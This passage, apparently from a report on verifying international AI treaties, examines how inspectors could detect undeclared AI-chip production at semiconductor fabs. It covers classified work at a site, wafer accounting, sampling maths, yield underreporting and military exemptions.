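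Inspectors can enter a declared fab, and many of its employees would normally know if somebody changed its products. Someone with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that changing the masks for an existing chip normally requires several approvals, leaves a paper trail and becomes known to many people in the company. Anyone who wanted to change the chip secretly would have to involve those people or deceive them.

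That protection would be weaker in a fab that already did classified work. The approvals would still exist, but everyone giving them could hold a clearance and face prosecution for talking. Their colleagues would be used to wafers they were not allowed to ask about, so an unexplained batch would not look like a violation. Interviews would also be harder, because employees could truthfully answer that the work was classified.

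Daley explains why inspectors would struggle to get around this. Drawing on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, he argues that inspections are hardest to agree on where permitted and prohibited activities share a site, because access that reassures one side can expose the other side's secrets. He wants monitoring systems to separate evidence of compliance from anything else they could reveal, and to let the inspected party check what the systems collected. He says it is still conjecture whether this can work for AI computing against a hostile state. Making it work would be at least as hard in a fab where some wafers carry encryption circuits.

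### What inspectors would have to count

Inspectors would first need to know which machines were in the building. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating a fab's maximum output from its floor area or number of lithography machines. This limit would be useful for a plant that claimed to have no advanced capacity, but far too loose for a busy fab. It would also have greatly overstated the output of the half-empty British plant at Newton Aycliffe.

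Next, inspectors would have to check that the number of wafers that entered the fab equals the number that left, plus any scrapped or still being processed. Consider a plant that starts 30,000 wafers a month and takes 12 weeks to finish each one, as Fort Meade typically did. It would have about 83,000 wafers in process at any time. The 300 wafers a month in the earlier example, enough for about 100,000 AI chips a year, would be 1 percent of monthly starts, so the records would have to be accurate to well under 1 percent, including test wafers and breakages.

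*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* describes a hypothetical system with instruments on the machines, checks on purchases of materials, and monitoring of everything that leaves the site. A meter on the lithography machines would provide an independent count. If each wafer needed 14 extreme ultraviolet exposures, 30,000 wafers would need 420,000, and the extra 300 wafers would add 4,200. Inspectors would have to allow for repeated exposures and test wafers, and that allowance could easily hide a difference that small.

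Even a perfect wafer count would not show what was on the wafers, so a fab could start the declared number and print an undeclared design on some of them. Inspectors would therefore need to compare a random sample with the declared designs. If a fraction f of the wafers carry an undeclared design, the sample needed for a probability p of catching at least one is roughly ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f). Inspectors would have to examine about 230 wafers a month for a 90 percent chance of finding a design on 1 percent of them. To catch a single batch of 36 wafers, enough for about 1,000 AI chips, among 30,000 with the same probability, they would need to examine about 1,900.

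The calculation works only if inspectors choose from every wafer in the plant, including any that the owner has not reported, so they would have to pick carriers from the production line themselves. They would also have to decide how much risk to accept, because the 90 percent figure is a choice, not a technical result. Daley gives an example from 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a nuclear test ban and the United States wanted seven, though neither number came from the science of detecting explosions.

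A fab's owner could also hide chips by underreporting yield. A fab that made only H100-sized chips, with 63 on each wafer, would produce 1.89 million a month from 30,000 wafers, including defective ones. If the owner reported a yield one percentage point too low, it could keep 18,900 working chips a month while declaring every wafer. Real fabs make many other products, which would reduce the number, but inspectors would still need test results for individual dies and proof that the fab had destroyed the rejects.

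Such detailed checks could be expensive. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* assumes in its cost estimate that inspectors can verify a fab's output without interrupting production, and warns that costs could otherwise be much higher. A single test is also unlikely to be enough. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reaches that conclusion about protecting chips from tampering, and recommends several layers of checks, with neutral outside verifiers and ways to share data without exposing trade secrets. Neutral verifiers might also be more acceptable than a rival state's inspectors for checking classified wafers.

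Inspectors could also find evidence in the later stages of production. Secret AI chips would still need packaging, usually high-bandwidth memory, and a data center. If inspectors tracked the memory as carefully as the processors, an unexplained shortage of memory could reveal chips that a wafer count had missed.

A government might still refuse any inspection of its military wafers and ask for an exemption. Even a small exemption could matter. GlobalFoundries must be able to supply the US military with at least the equivalent of about 530 wafers of 300 millimeters a year. That many wafers would produce about 15,000 AI chips on a 5-nanometer line with the yield in the earlier example. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a deliberately hidden data center with that many chips.
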